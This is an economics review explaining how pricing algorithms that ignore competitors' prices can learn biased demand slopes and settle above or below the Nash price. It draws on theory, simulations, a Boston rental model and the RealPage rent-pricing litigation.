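Three periods of data are enough to fix the price permanently. Suppose seller 1 charges 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the first three periods, while seller 2 charges 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Seller 1 sells 0.55, 0.55 and 0.7. It fits the line 1.2 − 0.75p, which makes 0.8 the best price. Seller 2 has seen the same combinations of price and sales in a different order, so it fits the same line and also charges 0.8. Both now sell 0.6, exactly as the line predicts. New data at 0.8 therefore don't change the line, and both sellers keep charging 0.8.

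If seller 2 had charged the same three prices in the same order as seller 1, both would have fitted the line 1 − 0.5p and moved to a price of 1. If their prices first move in opposite directions, the sellers can settle below the Nash price. For example, if seller 1 charges 0.4 and then 0.6 while seller 2 charges 0.6 and then 0.4, each sells 0.9 at the low price and 0.6 at the high one. Both conclude that customers are very sensitive to price and settle at 0.5, where they earn less than at the Nash price.

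Kirman found that two sellers that charge the same price in each of the first two periods go to the joint-monopoly price and stay there, which he calls "unconscious imitation". He also says that sellers starting from two periods cannot settle at the Nash price. That price requires r to be zero for both sellers. With only two observations, r is the change in the rival's price divided by the change in the seller's own, so one seller's r is the inverse of the other's and they cannot both be zero. A longer history can make both zero. If each seller switches between a price slightly above 2/3 and one equally far below it, and all four combinations occur equally often, neither seller's slope is biased and both stay at 2/3.

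The sellers can also settle at unequal prices. Kirman shows that any pair of positive prices can last if each seller holds a particular false belief about its demand. A seller that makes q sales at price p needs to believe that its demand curve is a line with intercept 2q and slope −q/p. This line predicts current sales correctly and implies that the current price maximizes revenue. Every pair of prices at which both sellers make some sales is therefore a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The concept rules out very little in this market because a seller that always charges the same price sees only one point on its demand curve, and many lines pass through that point.

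Once both prices stop moving, the sellers' model class contains the true demand curve. With the rival's price fixed at 1, seller 1's true demand is 1.5 − p, a straight line that it could have fitted. But leaving out the rival's price gave seller 1 a false slope while prices were moving, and the error persists because prices no longer vary. The advertiser that never varies its effort keeps its error for the same reason. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) quotes a 1983 passage in which Kirman wrote that "the model learns from the agents". He meant that the sellers' beliefs, mistaken or not, shape the market outcome that then appears to confirm them.

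### A profitable price cut that looks like a loss

Two sellers have settled at a price of 1, where each sells 0.5 and earns 0.5. Seller 1 considers cutting its price to 0.75. Its fitted line, 1 − 0.5p, predicts sales of 0.625 and revenue of 0.469, so the cut looks like a loss of 6%. But if the rival stayed at 1, seller 1 would sell 0.75 and earn 0.5625, a gain of 12.5%. Seller 1 rejects the cut because its data come from periods in which the rival's price always moved with its own.

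The line would be exactly right if both sellers changed their prices together. If both cut to 0.75, each would sell 0.625 and earn 0.469, as predicted. Each seller has learned the demand curve that a single owner of both shops would face, so it charges what that owner would charge. More generally, an oblivious seller sets the price that an informed one would set if it expected its rival to match a fraction r of any price change. Economists use a "conduct parameter" to describe how far sellers behave like a single firm. Baek and colleagues show that the correlation between the two prices can be read as a conduct parameter when the sellers' histories are symmetric, with 0 giving the Nash price and 1 the joint monopoly price.

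Each seller's mistake lowers its own revenue but raises its rival's by more. By charging 1 instead of 0.75, seller 1 gives up 0.0625 in revenue. Its rival, which also charges 1, sells 0.5 instead of 0.375 and gains 0.125. Since both make the same mistake, both earn 0.5, compared with 0.444 at the Nash price. Cooper and colleagues likewise show that sellers can earn more with a monopoly model than at the Nash equilibrium. Customers are worse off. In the example, they pay 50% more than the Nash price and buy a quarter less.

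Neither seller threatens the other or rewards it for keeping its price high, and neither needs to know that the other exists. Each seller's sales match its forecast exactly, so it has no reason, from its own records, to doubt the line.

### Whether the data make up for the missing rival

Cooper and colleagues examined an argument for leaving competitors out of a seller's model. Some work in revenue management had conjectured that a monopoly model may incorporate competition anyway, because the seller estimates it from sales made in a competitive market.

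The conjecture accounts for the level of the rival's price through the intercept. A seller therefore finds its best reply to a constant rival price and, on average, to one that varies independently of its own. The conjecture works best for the sellers that know their slope, because each new sales figure updates the intercept to reflect what the rival has been charging.

The conjecture fails when prices move together, even though every observation comes from a competitive market. The seller then mistakes the effect of its rival's price changes for part of its customers' response to its own price. More data of the same kind make the estimate of −b + c r more precise but no closer to −b. In the example, sellers with r = 1 charge the same price as a monopolist.

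A seller can reach the Nash price without knowing about its rivals if it knows how its profit responds to its own price. Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra (2013), in *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules*, compare two kinds of seller, both of which ignore everyone else's prices. One kind fits a line, as Kirman's sellers do. The other uses the slope of its profit at its current price to move its price in the direction that raises profit. The market can have any number of sellers and a curved demand function. The line-fitting sellers still move towards prices at which predicted and actual sales agree, and their starting prices determine which of these prices they reach. If the second kind's prices settle, they settle at the Nash price.

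In a market with both kinds of seller, those that follow the profit slope typically earn more than the average line-fitting seller, provided the slope-followers' prices are stable. This gives line-fitting sellers a reason to switch. But as more of them switch, the slope-followers' prices can become unstable and their profits can fall, which leads some sellers to return to fitting lines. In Anufriev and colleagues' simulations, this cycle can repeat indefinitely, so line fitting, which misjudges demand, can persist alongside the better-informed method.

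A pricing contest at a 2017 conference in Amsterdam also gives some evidence of how ignoring rivals hurts a seller. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (van de Geer, den Boer and colleagues, 2018) describes how eight teams' algorithms competed in 5,000 simulations, both in pairs and all together. Ignoring competition did more harm when there were more sellers or when customers were more sensitive to price. Algorithms with linear demand models did very well in pairs but poorly in the eight-seller market. One of these assumed that sales depended only on the seller's own price, though it also tried random prices from time to time.

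The contest scored each algorithm on its share of total revenue, so an algorithm could gain by taking customers from the others even if everyone earned less. It also matched different algorithms against one another, whereas Kirman's sellers profit from their mistake only because both make it. The contest therefore doesn't contradict the higher profits in the two-seller model, but it suggests that a seller should not count on those profits.

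### Whether prices really come to rest

Kirman reports simulations, done with Brousseau, in which the sellers' starting histories were not chosen to fit a resting point. When the sellers remember all their past data, prices usually keep cycling, but more and more slowly, because each new observation counts for less as the record grows. Someone who watched for a limited time could easily conclude that prices had settled.

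The researchers limited the sellers' memory to remove the effect of the growing record. With two periods of memory, prices hovered around a/(2b), which is 0.5 in the example market and matches the formula for r = −1. They occasionally moved away, sometimes far, before returning. With five periods of memory, prices stayed close to the Nash price for long stretches but eventually left it.

Kirman attributes these departures to how little prices move near the apparent resting point. When a seller's recent prices are almost identical, a tiny difference in sales can greatly change the slope it estimates. If the prices were exactly equal, the slope would be undefined. In the simulations, random noise in the sellers' payoffs made the swings larger, although one might expect a little noise to help by spreading out the observations. The noise changed their estimated demand curves for reasons unrelated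 to price, and large price changes followed.

Cooper and colleagues (2015) leave this difficulty open, because their sellers never vary prices in order to learn. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) consider this a crucial omission, since noisy sales can mislead a seller that does not experiment, even one without rivals.

The wide range of resting prices also depends on carefully chosen histories. According to Baek and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues pick a target price and work backwards to a three-period, noise-free history that keeps the sellers at that price. The sequence above that ended at 0.8 is an example. This method proves that a price can last, but it does not show how often sellers would reach it. The history must have the right average as well as the right correlation. If the early prices in that example had all been 0.1 lower, they would have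 averaged 0.7, and both sellers would have charged about 0.78 based on their fitted lines. That joint move would have become part of the data and raised the correlation between their prices.

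## Rents set from past prices and sales

Cooper and colleagues chose their sellers' early prices so that a particular outcome would last. Baek and colleagues start with early prices that are unrelated to one another and work out where prices go from there. They prove that if the sellers begin at similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their prices end up above it, even though the early data doesn't bias their estimates.

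The market can have any number of sellers. Seller i sells

q_i = a − b p_i + c × (average price of its rivals) + noise.

During an exploration phase covering the first K periods, each seller sets random prices around its own average, independently of the others. In each of the next T periods, it estimates demand from its whole record of prices and sales, ignoring its rivals' prices, and sets the price that is best under that estimate, without experimenting further. The exploration phase represents whatever prices a business has on file when it installs the software, such as those a manager once set by hand, so it need not be a deliberate test.

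### From independent prices to correlated ones

In the earlier example market, with a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, the Nash price is 2/3 and the joint-monopoly price is 1. Suppose two sellers each explore for 100 periods, charging prices that average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Apart from chance, their prices are uncorrelated, so leaving out the rival's price does not bias the estimated slope. Each seller estimates the true slope of −1, and its first price after exploring is 0.725, the best reply to a rival that charges 0.9.

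That is a sensible response to the data, but both sellers make the same cut at the same time. Each seller's data now include a period in which both prices were 0.175 below average. During exploration, the squared deviations of a seller's prices from their average added up to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. The joint cut adds about 0.03 to this total and about 0.03 to the sum of the products of the two sellers' deviations, which had been zero. The coefficient r, from regressing the rival's price on the seller's own, therefore rises from 0 to 0.03/0.28, or about 0.11. The fitted line becomes a little flatter, and the next price is 0.74.

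This price is also well below average for both sellers, so it adds to the correlation. Both charge around 0.81 after about 25 periods and settle at around 0.84 after 100. With an unbiased slope, they would have drifted down to 0.67.

To follow the process in general, Baek and colleagues let K and T grow large together. The randomness then averages out, and prices follow a smooth path. Time runs on a clock τ, which is the number of periods so far divided by K, so pricing begins at τ = 1. If P_i is seller i's current price and U_i is the average of all its prices so far, then

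dU_i/dτ = (P_i − U_i)/τ

dV_ij/dτ = (P_i − U_i)(P_j − U_j).

In the first equation, a seller's average price moves towards its current price, more slowly as its record gets longer. In the second, V_ij is a running total of how the prices of sellers i and j vary together. It grows when both prices are above their averages or both are below, and shrinks when one is above and the other below. V_ii measures how much seller i's own price has varied, and it can only grow. At τ = 1, V_ij is zero for any two different sellers because they explored independently.

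These quantities determine the next price. Let r_i be the average of V_ij over seller i's rivals, divided by V_ii, and let R_i be the average of the rivals' past prices. Then

P_i = (a + c R_i − c r_i U_i) / (2(b − c r_i)).

When r_i is zero, this is the best reply to the rivals' average past price. A larger r_i flattens the fitted line, which makes the denominator smaller. The line must still pass through the seller's average price and average sales, so its intercept also drops. The last term in the numerator is this drop. The flattening has the larger effect, so the price rises. If the fitted line does not slope downwards, the seller charges the highest price the model allows.

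### Why the correlation lasts

The two sellers' prices in the example became positively correlated because both moved in the same direction. In general, all sellers' prices move in the same direction if every seller's average exploration price is above its best reply to its rivals' average price, or if every seller's is below. In the example market, the best reply to a rival's average price of p is 0.5 + 0.25p. Two sellers that explore around 0.8 and 0.75 have best replies of about 0.69 and 0.70, so both cut their prices. If they explore around 0.9 and 0.7, the first seller cuts its price to 0.675 while the second raises its price to 0.725, and their prices start out negatively correlated.

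Baek and colleagues then prove that once every seller's price is below its own running average, all the prices stay below their averages. The running averages are then all falling. For this pattern to break, one seller's price would have to be the first to rise past its average. When it reaches the average, P_i − U_i is zero, so by the two equations, that seller's average, variance and covariances stop changing, and so does the slope of its fitted line. But the line's intercept depends on the rivals' average prices, which are still falling. The intercept therefore falls too, which lowers the seller's price before it can cross its average. The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies when all the prices start above their running averages.

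As long as the prices stay on the same side of their averages, the products in the second equation are never negative, so the covariances never shrink. Each seller therefore charges at least its best reply to its rivals' average past price, so the long-run price can't end below the Nash price. If the lowest long-run average were below the Nash price, that seller's best reply would be above its average. It would keep charging more than its average, so the average would have to rise.

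For sellers that start low, the proof must also rule out prices rising to the Nash price and stopping there. The rise leaves a positive covariance between the sellers' prices, so a seller whose rivals have averaged the Nash price charges more than that. The sellers therefore cannot settle at the Nash price, and they exceed it after a delay. Sellers that start high are above it throughout.

### Where prices end up

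The theorem doesn't give the size of the overcharge. Baek and colleagues calculate it for sellers that all explore around the same price s with the same amount of noise. As the noise becomes very small and the pricing phase very long, there are two outcomes:

- If s is between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price, the sellers end at s.
- If s is below the Nash price or above the joint-monopoly price, they end at the joint-monopoly price, or at the highest allowed price if that is lower.

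Sellers starting at 0.5 end up charging more than sellers starting at 0.8 because their prices have to move further together. To stay at 0.8, sellers in the example market need an r of 0.5. When their exploration prices barely varied, a brief joint dip produces that much correlation and hardly changes their average price. Sellers starting at 0.5 cannot stay there, because no positive r supports a price below 2/3. They have to raise their prices, and the joint increase is so much larger than the noise in their early prices that r approaches 1.

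More noise during exploration brings prices closer to Nash, because each seller then has more variation of its own that is unrelated to its rivals' prices. This is why the sellers that explored around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05, ended at 0.84. With the same noise, sellers that start at 0.5 still end within 1% of the joint-monopoly price. (Sellers that keep experimenting throughout are a different case.)

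Sellers that start just below the Nash price can end up with very different outcomes from sellers that start exactly at it. Baek and colleagues simulated two sellers that explored around 0.66, where the Nash price was 0.667, for 100 periods and then set prices for another 9,900. Prices stayed near Nash in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and moved close to the joint-monopoly price in the rest. The average of the 100 exploration prices has a standard error of 0.005, and the gap to the Nash price is only 0.007, so random variation in those prices could determine which outcome a run reached. Sellers that explored around 0.75 and 0.85 had a similar average final price, but their runs clustered around that average, while hardly any runs in the first set ended near theirs.

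### How often sellers start this way

To estimate how common these starts are, Baek and colleagues assume that early prices cluster. Two sellers pick their average exploration prices at random from a range that includes the Nash price, and the others pick theirs at random between those two. Under this assumption, the chance that all sellers start on the same side of their best replies is at least 25%, for any number of sellers and any demand parameters with b larger than c. When c is half of b, the chance is at least 37.5% with two sellers and 42% with ten.

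The clustering matters a lot when there are many sellers, because if each one picked its price independently from the whole range, the chance would shrink exponentially with their number. Baek and colleagues point out that businesses tend to set prices near the going rate. This fits a little awkwardly with sellers whose demand model ignores rivals, but a manager may well have looked at competitors' prices before the software took over.

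Starting outside this region doesn't guarantee a competitive outcome either. In simulations with ten sellers and clustered starting prices, 79% of the price ranges tried led to an average final price above the Nash price. The lowest average was 0.652, slightly below Nash, and the highest was 1. With two sellers, prices always converge to a point inside the region or on its edge. If they converge to a point inside it and the sellers later explore again around their new prices, prices end up above Nash after the second round.

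### A simulated rental market in Boston

Baek and colleagues also tried the routine on a model of the apartment market in central Boston. They took 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households from census survey data, and treated each rental as a separate landlord. Each household chooses one of the rentals or something outside the market, based on its income, the rent and the apartment's features. They took the households' preferences from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026).

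A landlord who lets an apartment today gives up the chance to let it later, and this opportunity cost does not appear in the data. For each rental, the researchers chose the cost that would make its observed rent the best reply to all the other rents. The observed rents are therefore the Nash rents by assumption. For the middle half of the rentals, the rents that would maximise the landlords' combined profit are about 24% to 26% higher than the observed rents.

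The simulated landlords explored for 50 periods and then set rents for the next 450. Each fitted a curve to its own rents and share of renters. The researchers varied the average exploration rent from 20% below the observed level to 30% above. Over most of this range, the median final rent was above the observed level. The 10th-percentile rent was too, except for starts near the observed level. Rents rose most when the landlords had explored well below or well above the observed level, and the rise was steeper on the low side. Noisier exploration weakened the effect, especially for high starts. Wider differences between landlords' starting rents also weakened it. In separate runs that started 20% above or below the observed level, rents were already elevated after five pricing periods, and most of the increase came within the first 50.

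These results show that the mechanism also operates in a simulated market with hundreds of different products, curved demand and a limited number of periods. The simulation assumes that Boston's actual rents are competitive, so the results are not evidence that those rents are too high.

The largest simulated increases also come from unlikely starting points. If observed rents are competitive, landlords who install pricing software will mostly have records that centre on those rents, which is where the simulated increase is smallest. The steep increases on the low side occur when landlords start out charging around 20% less than the observed rents. But for more than three-quarters of the rentals, the model assumes an opportunity cost of over 80% of the observed rent, so most of these landlords would be letting apartments for less than that cost during the exploration phase.

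The demand estimates have also changed since the 2024 draft. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) quotes that draft as finding that a 1% increase in one building's rent reduces demand for that building by 4.79%, and that a 1% increase across the market reduces demand by 1.93%. In the 2026 version, these figures are 3.26% and 1.30%. On the newer estimates, renters appear less sensitive to rent than the simulation assumes, which could change the size of the simulated effects.

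### Rents in buildings that use pricing software

Calder-Wang and Kim studied what happened when real landlords adopted pricing software. They combined data on annual rents and occupancy in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with hand-collected records of which management companies used which program. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The two main programs were YieldStar, owned by the software company RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

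Software can raise rents without any coordination, by reacting faster to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found clear signs of this. During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and filled fewer. However, in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster reactions don't easily explain this pattern, because rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction if the software only helped landlords follow demand. Rising costs in the same neighbourhoods could also produce the pattern, so the researchers ran a more formal test.

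They estimated renters' demand in ten cities, excluding Boston, and compared two hypotheses. In one, each owner maximises its own profit. In the other, all users of the same program maximise their combined profit. Each hypothesis implies a markup for every building, and subtracting that markup from the rent gives the building's implied cost. If the hypothesis is right, the unexplained part of that cost should be unrelated to how many close substitutes the building has. For 2009–2017, the data favoured combined profit for the users of each program, with test statistics of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, both above the 1.96 threshold for significance. For the merged company in 2018–2019, the statistic was 1.48, which is inconclusive. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs.

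Calder-Wang and Kim put the difference in markup at about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, which comes to about $105 million a month across the 4.2 million apartments that use the software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had earlier made a much higher estimate of $70 a month per apartment and $3.8 billion for 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis* by NLIHC, a housing advocacy group. The Council did not test for coordination. Its formula assumes that owners face demand more like a monopolist's as more apartments use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate may be lower partly because the number of apartments is fixed, according to an argument by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol published by PYMNTS.

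Calder-Wang and Kim say that their test, which compares patterns of rents, cannot identify what caused those patterns. The possible causes they mention include algorithms that learn to coordinate, price experiments that competitors run at the same time, software designed to maximise combined profit, and a demand model that ignores competitors, as in Cooper and colleagues' work.

RealPage's published descriptions of its software fit more than one of these. The company says a property's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rent, which suggests an oblivious seller. But it also says the software estimates renters' sensitivity to price from pooled, anonymised rents. Outsiders do not know whether the software calculates how many renters one landlord would lose by raising its rent alone, or how many the landlords using it would lose if they all raised rents together.

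The differences between the programs give mixed evidence about the cause. Oblivious landlords' prices can become correlated even if the landlords share nothing, so if this were the whole explanation, one might expect coordination between users of different programs too. The test found no significant coordination of this kind, but that does not rule it out. An explanation based only on pooled private data would have to account for why LRO's users also appeared to price jointly, even though the Justice Department has said that LRO needed less private data from competitors than YieldStar did.

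Pooled data can also change rents without collusion, because landlords who know more about the market may set different rents even while competing (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026). Their preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, proposes a method to distinguish this effect from collusion, where rents are so high that landlords could sustain them only by punishing anyone who charged less.

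### The RealPage cases and the law

The lawsuits against RealPage and its customers concern shared data and shared recommendations, neither of which is in Baek and colleagues' model. According to the allegations described in the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, the software collects data on rents, occupancy and lease renewals from competing landlords and recommends a rent for each apartment, so hundreds of landlords in a city receive similar recommendations based on the same data. RealPage says landlords may change or ignore its recommendations, but they accept 80% to 90% of them, according to press reports cited by Calder-Wang and Kim.

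The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. Renters had begun filing class actions in 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling companies deny wrongdoing and agreed to change some business practices. The parties settled before the court had decided whether the software broke the law.

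Some states have pursued their own claims. In the Tennessee litigation, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but could not claim damages for residents whom the private settlements already covered (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). In a separate case in North Carolina, RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary and one of the landlords in that case, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

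American price-fixing law requires proof of an agreement between competitors, which is difficult to establish when each landlord deals only with a software company. McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law is inadequate for arrangements like RealPage's, and that new laws should target their essential features without burdening other arrangements. Laws that prohibited landlords from pooling private data or using a common service to set rents would cover the conduct alleged in these cases, but not that of Baek and colleagues' sellers, each of which could write its own software and use only its own records.

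## Sellers that keep experimenting, and sellers that watch their rivals

Baek and colleagues' sellers stop testing prices once the software takes over, and none of them can add a rival's price to its demand model. Wu and Zeevi let sellers keep testing, and each seller can be either oblivious to its rivals' prices or *informed*, meaning that its demand model includes them. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to get high prices, because a seller that does so ends up worse off than one that models them.

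Demand is again a straight line plus random noise. Each seller applies the estimate-then-optimise routine to its whole record, but now adds a random change to every price. These changes are independent across sellers and can stay the same size or shrink over time.

### When the tests fade away

Tests cost money, so a seller would like to make them smaller as it learns. But if the tests shrink so fast that the total variation in its prices stops growing, the noise in its sales leaves a permanent error in its estimated slope.

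Wu and Zeevi prove that if all the sellers are oblivious and their tests fade more slowly than that, each seller's average price converges, but the limit can differ from run to run. The limit depends on r, the coefficient from regressing the rival's price on the seller's own, which depends on how the two prices happened to move.

They simulated two sellers with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.4 (α = 2.5, β = −1 and γ = 0.4 in their notation). The Nash price is then 1.56 and the joint-monopoly price 2.08. The runs lasted 80,000 periods and began from a wide range of prices. When both sellers followed the same schedule, with a variance of 0.3/(n + 1)^0.85 in period n, the typical random change shrank from about 0.4 to less than 0.005. The two sellers' average prices ended close together, and most runs ended above the Nash price.

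Wu and Zeevi then gave the sellers different schedules, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.9 instead of 0.85. By the end, one seller's typical random change was still about 0.18, while the other's was about 0.003. Prices in these runs clustered around the Nash price, and none ended near the joint-monopoly price.

This is because the numerator of r, the sum of the products of the two sellers' price deviations, is the same for both sellers, but each seller divides it by the sum of its own squared price deviations. If that sum is 100 times larger for seller 1 than for seller 2, seller 1's r must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so its slope is nearly right, while seller 2's r can lie anywhere between −10 and 10.

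Wu and Zeevi found the same pattern using a different form of regression and sellers that occasionally charge a completely random price. They think sellers are unlikely to have equal schedules without coordination, so they regard the high prices as fragile.

### A race to test more

*Regret* is the revenue a seller loses compared with the best price it could have charged against the prices its rivals actually set. If one seller tests much more than the others, its regret per period goes to zero, because it learns its true best reply. The others generally keep losing revenue at a steady rate, unless the bias from their rivals' prices averages out to exactly zero.

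A seller can escape that position by testing more, which gives its rivals a reason to test more too. Wu and Zeevi call this the "spiral-up". It ends with every seller making random price changes of constant size, because total variation could grow faster only if the price swings kept getting larger.

Constant tests bring oblivious sellers to the Nash price. Their prices may drift together at first, but the drift slows as prices settle, while each seller's independent tests add separate variation in every period. The joint movement therefore makes up a shrinking share of the record, and r goes to zero. Wu and Zeevi's proof requires the tests to be strong relative to the influence of rivals' prices. None of their 18 simulated markets met this condition, yet prices converged in all of them, so the condition is most likely much stricter than necessary.

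Price tests reduce a seller's revenue for as long as they continue. Revenue is quadratic in the seller's own price, so moving z away from the best price loses bz², and random changes lose an average of b times their variance per period. In the earlier example market, with a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, tests with a standard deviation of 0.1 cost 0.01 per period, or about 2% of revenue at the Nash price. Too much exploration also hurt performance significantly in the pricing contest that van de Geer and colleagues describe.

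Convergence to the Nash price, which is 0.67 here, can be very slow. The two sellers that tested prices around 0.9 for 100 periods, with a standard deviation of 0.05, settled at about 0.84 when they stopped testing. If they had kept making independent random changes of the same size, their prices, ignoring chance, would have been about 0.76 after 1,000 periods, 0.72 after 10,000 and 0.69 after 100,000. For a shop that sets one price a day, 10,000 periods is 27 years. Even after 10,000 periods, each seller would earn about 0.46 per period after subtracting the profit lost to testing, more than the 0.444 it would earn at the Nash price.

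The argument for the race also assumes that sellers want to reduce their regret, but lower regret need not mean higher revenue. In the example market, two oblivious sellers with r = 0.5 charge 0.8 and earn 0.48 each. Suppose seller 1 tests so much that it learns the true slope, while seller 2's r stays at 0.5. Seller 1 ends up charging about 0.69 and seller 2 about 0.77. Seller 1's regret falls from 0.01 to zero, but it still earns about 0.48, before the cost of the extra tests, because seller 2's price has fallen too. A seller that cares about long-run revenue may therefore have little reason to start the race.

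### Choosing whether to model rivals

Wu and Zeevi's informed seller models its sales as depending on every seller's price. It predicts that each rival will charge the average of that rival's past prices, and chooses its best reply to that prediction. Because the model includes rivals' prices, they do not bias the estimated slope, so the seller can reduce its price experiments over time. If all sellers do this, prices converge to the Nash equilibrium and the cost of experimenting per period goes to zero.

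The choice between the two models can then be treated as a game. The table gives long-run revenue per period in a market with a = 2.5, b = 1 and c = 0.6. An oblivious seller makes constant random changes with a variance of 0.1. Seller 1's revenue comes first in each cell.

| | Seller 2 oblivious | Seller 2 informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 oblivious | 3.09, 3.09 | 3.09, 3.19 |
| Seller 1 informed | 3.19, 3.09 | 3.19, 3.19 |

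Prices average the Nash price in all four cells, but an oblivious seller earns 0.10 less because of its tests. Modelling the rival is therefore dominant (better whatever the other seller does), and the only equilibrium is for both sellers to be informed. Wu and Zeevi extend this result to any number of sellers. In their simulations of 60,000 periods, two informed sellers earned 3.19 each. When an oblivious seller faced an informed one, the oblivious seller earned 3.09 and the informed seller earned 3.19.

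The table assumes that oblivious sellers test at a constant rate. If two oblivious sellers' tests fade at the same rate, the sellers often end above the Nash price and can earn more than 3.19 each, compared with 3.91 each at the joint-monopoly price. Wu and Zeevi exclude this outcome because they expect the race to end it, so the case for modelling rivals depends partly on the race.

Prices can stay above Nash even when one seller is informed. Wu and Zeevi consider an informed seller that can predict its rival's next price exactly, including the random part. When an oblivious rival tests a higher price, the informed seller raises its own price at once, so the rival loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. In the example market, the oblivious seller settles at about 0.71 and the informed one at about 0.68, both above the Nash price of 0.67. In the market in the table, simulated revenue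 was 3.14 for the oblivious seller and 3.41 for the informed one, so being informed pays even better.

No seller can foresee a random price change, but software can react to one so quickly that the effect is nearly the same. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used high-frequency data to show that some online retailers respond automatically when a rival changes its price. In their model, simple algorithms that base a firm's price on its rivals' prices can raise price levels, even though the firms compete.

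### Tests that move together

The sellers discussed so far run their price tests independently. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study what happens when the tests are correlated. In each batch, every seller tests small price changes around a base price. It then fits a line to the data from that batch alone and moves its base price part of the way towards the price that the line predicts is best. Over time, the batches get longer and the tested changes get smaller.

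A *conjectural variation* is a seller's belief about how much a rival's price will change when it changes its own. The economist Arthur Bowley introduced the idea in 1924. If seller i believes that seller j will follow a fraction Aij of any price change, its best price satisfies

qi + pi × (∂qi/∂pi + Σj Aij ∂qi/∂pj) = 0,

where qi is its sales and the sum covers its rivals. With every Aij at zero, this is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium.

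Critics have objected that the theory does not explain where such beliefs come from. Light and Wang's sellers have no beliefs about their rivals' reactions, and some may not know that they have rivals. But if a seller does not observe any rival's price, its regression leads it to act as if

Aij = Cov(Zi, Zj) / Var(Zi),

where Zi is seller i's random test and Zj is seller j's. This is the omitted-variable bias from the earlier sections, except that it now comes only from the tests. If the tests are independent, Aij is zero and prices converge to Nash. Otherwise A affects prices just as r did before, so two sellers in the example market that both have an A of 0.5 settle at 0.8.

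Shared software could produce this correlation. Suppose two sellers use the same program to switch between a normal price and a slightly higher test price. In half of the periods, chosen at random, the program gives each seller a 75% chance of charging the test price, and in the other half a 25% chance. Otherwise the sellers' choices are independent. Then A is 0.25, and both sellers settle at about 0.73, 9% above the Nash price, even though neither has seen the other's price or sales.

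Light and Wang prove that prices converge if each seller's own price affects its sales strongly enough relative to the effect of its rivals' prices. In a two-seller linear market with A ≥ 0, the condition is c(1 + 3A) < 2b, which holds in the example market for any A below 1. When the condition fails, prices may cycle, but each seller still moves its price in the direction that would raise its revenue if its rivals followed as A implies.

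According to Light and Wang, Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) also identify correlated tests as a cause of high prices. They study two oblivious sellers with linear demand and, as Wu and Zeevi report, derive a stability condition under which prices converge to the Nash equilibrium.

Prices can also become correlated because sellers copy one another. *Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of imitation, which Light and Wang say can push prices towards collusive levels. Suppose seller 2 in the example market matches seller 1's test in half of all periods and makes an independent test of the same size in the rest. Then A is 0.5 for both sellers, and they settle at 0.8.

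*From Imitation to Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of sellers competed for 1,200 rounds. Participants chose how much to produce without knowing how output affected their profits, and they saw everyone's output and profit after each round. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 rounds, began to fall after 100, and eventually reached collusive levels, which in such a market means high prices. Participants had plenty of time to learn other strategies, so imitation may not explain the later fall.

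### Watching only some rivals

Many sellers watch only a few of their competitors. Light and Wang show that this can push prices below the Nash level, even if the price experiments of every pair of sellers are positively correlated.

In their example, three small sellers watch a large one but not each other, and the large one watches everybody. The correlation between any two small sellers' tests is 0.1, and between each small seller's tests and the large seller's it is about 0.45. The large seller's tests alone would produce a correlation of 0.45², or about 0.2, between two small sellers' tests. Because the actual correlation is only 0.1, the small sellers' tests tend to move in opposite directions once a small seller's regression has accounted for the large seller's price. Each small seller therefore acts as if the other two will each cut their price by an eighth of any increase in its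 own.

The effect on prices is small in a market like the earlier example. Suppose each of the four sellers sells 1 − p + 0.5 × (average price of its rivals), so that the Nash price is again 0.667. The small sellers then charge 0.65 and the large one about 0.66. If no seller watched its rivals, the small sellers would charge about 0.72 and the large one about 0.77 after the same tests. Prices can fall below the Nash price as sellers begin to watch some of their rivals, and rise back to it when they watch all of them.

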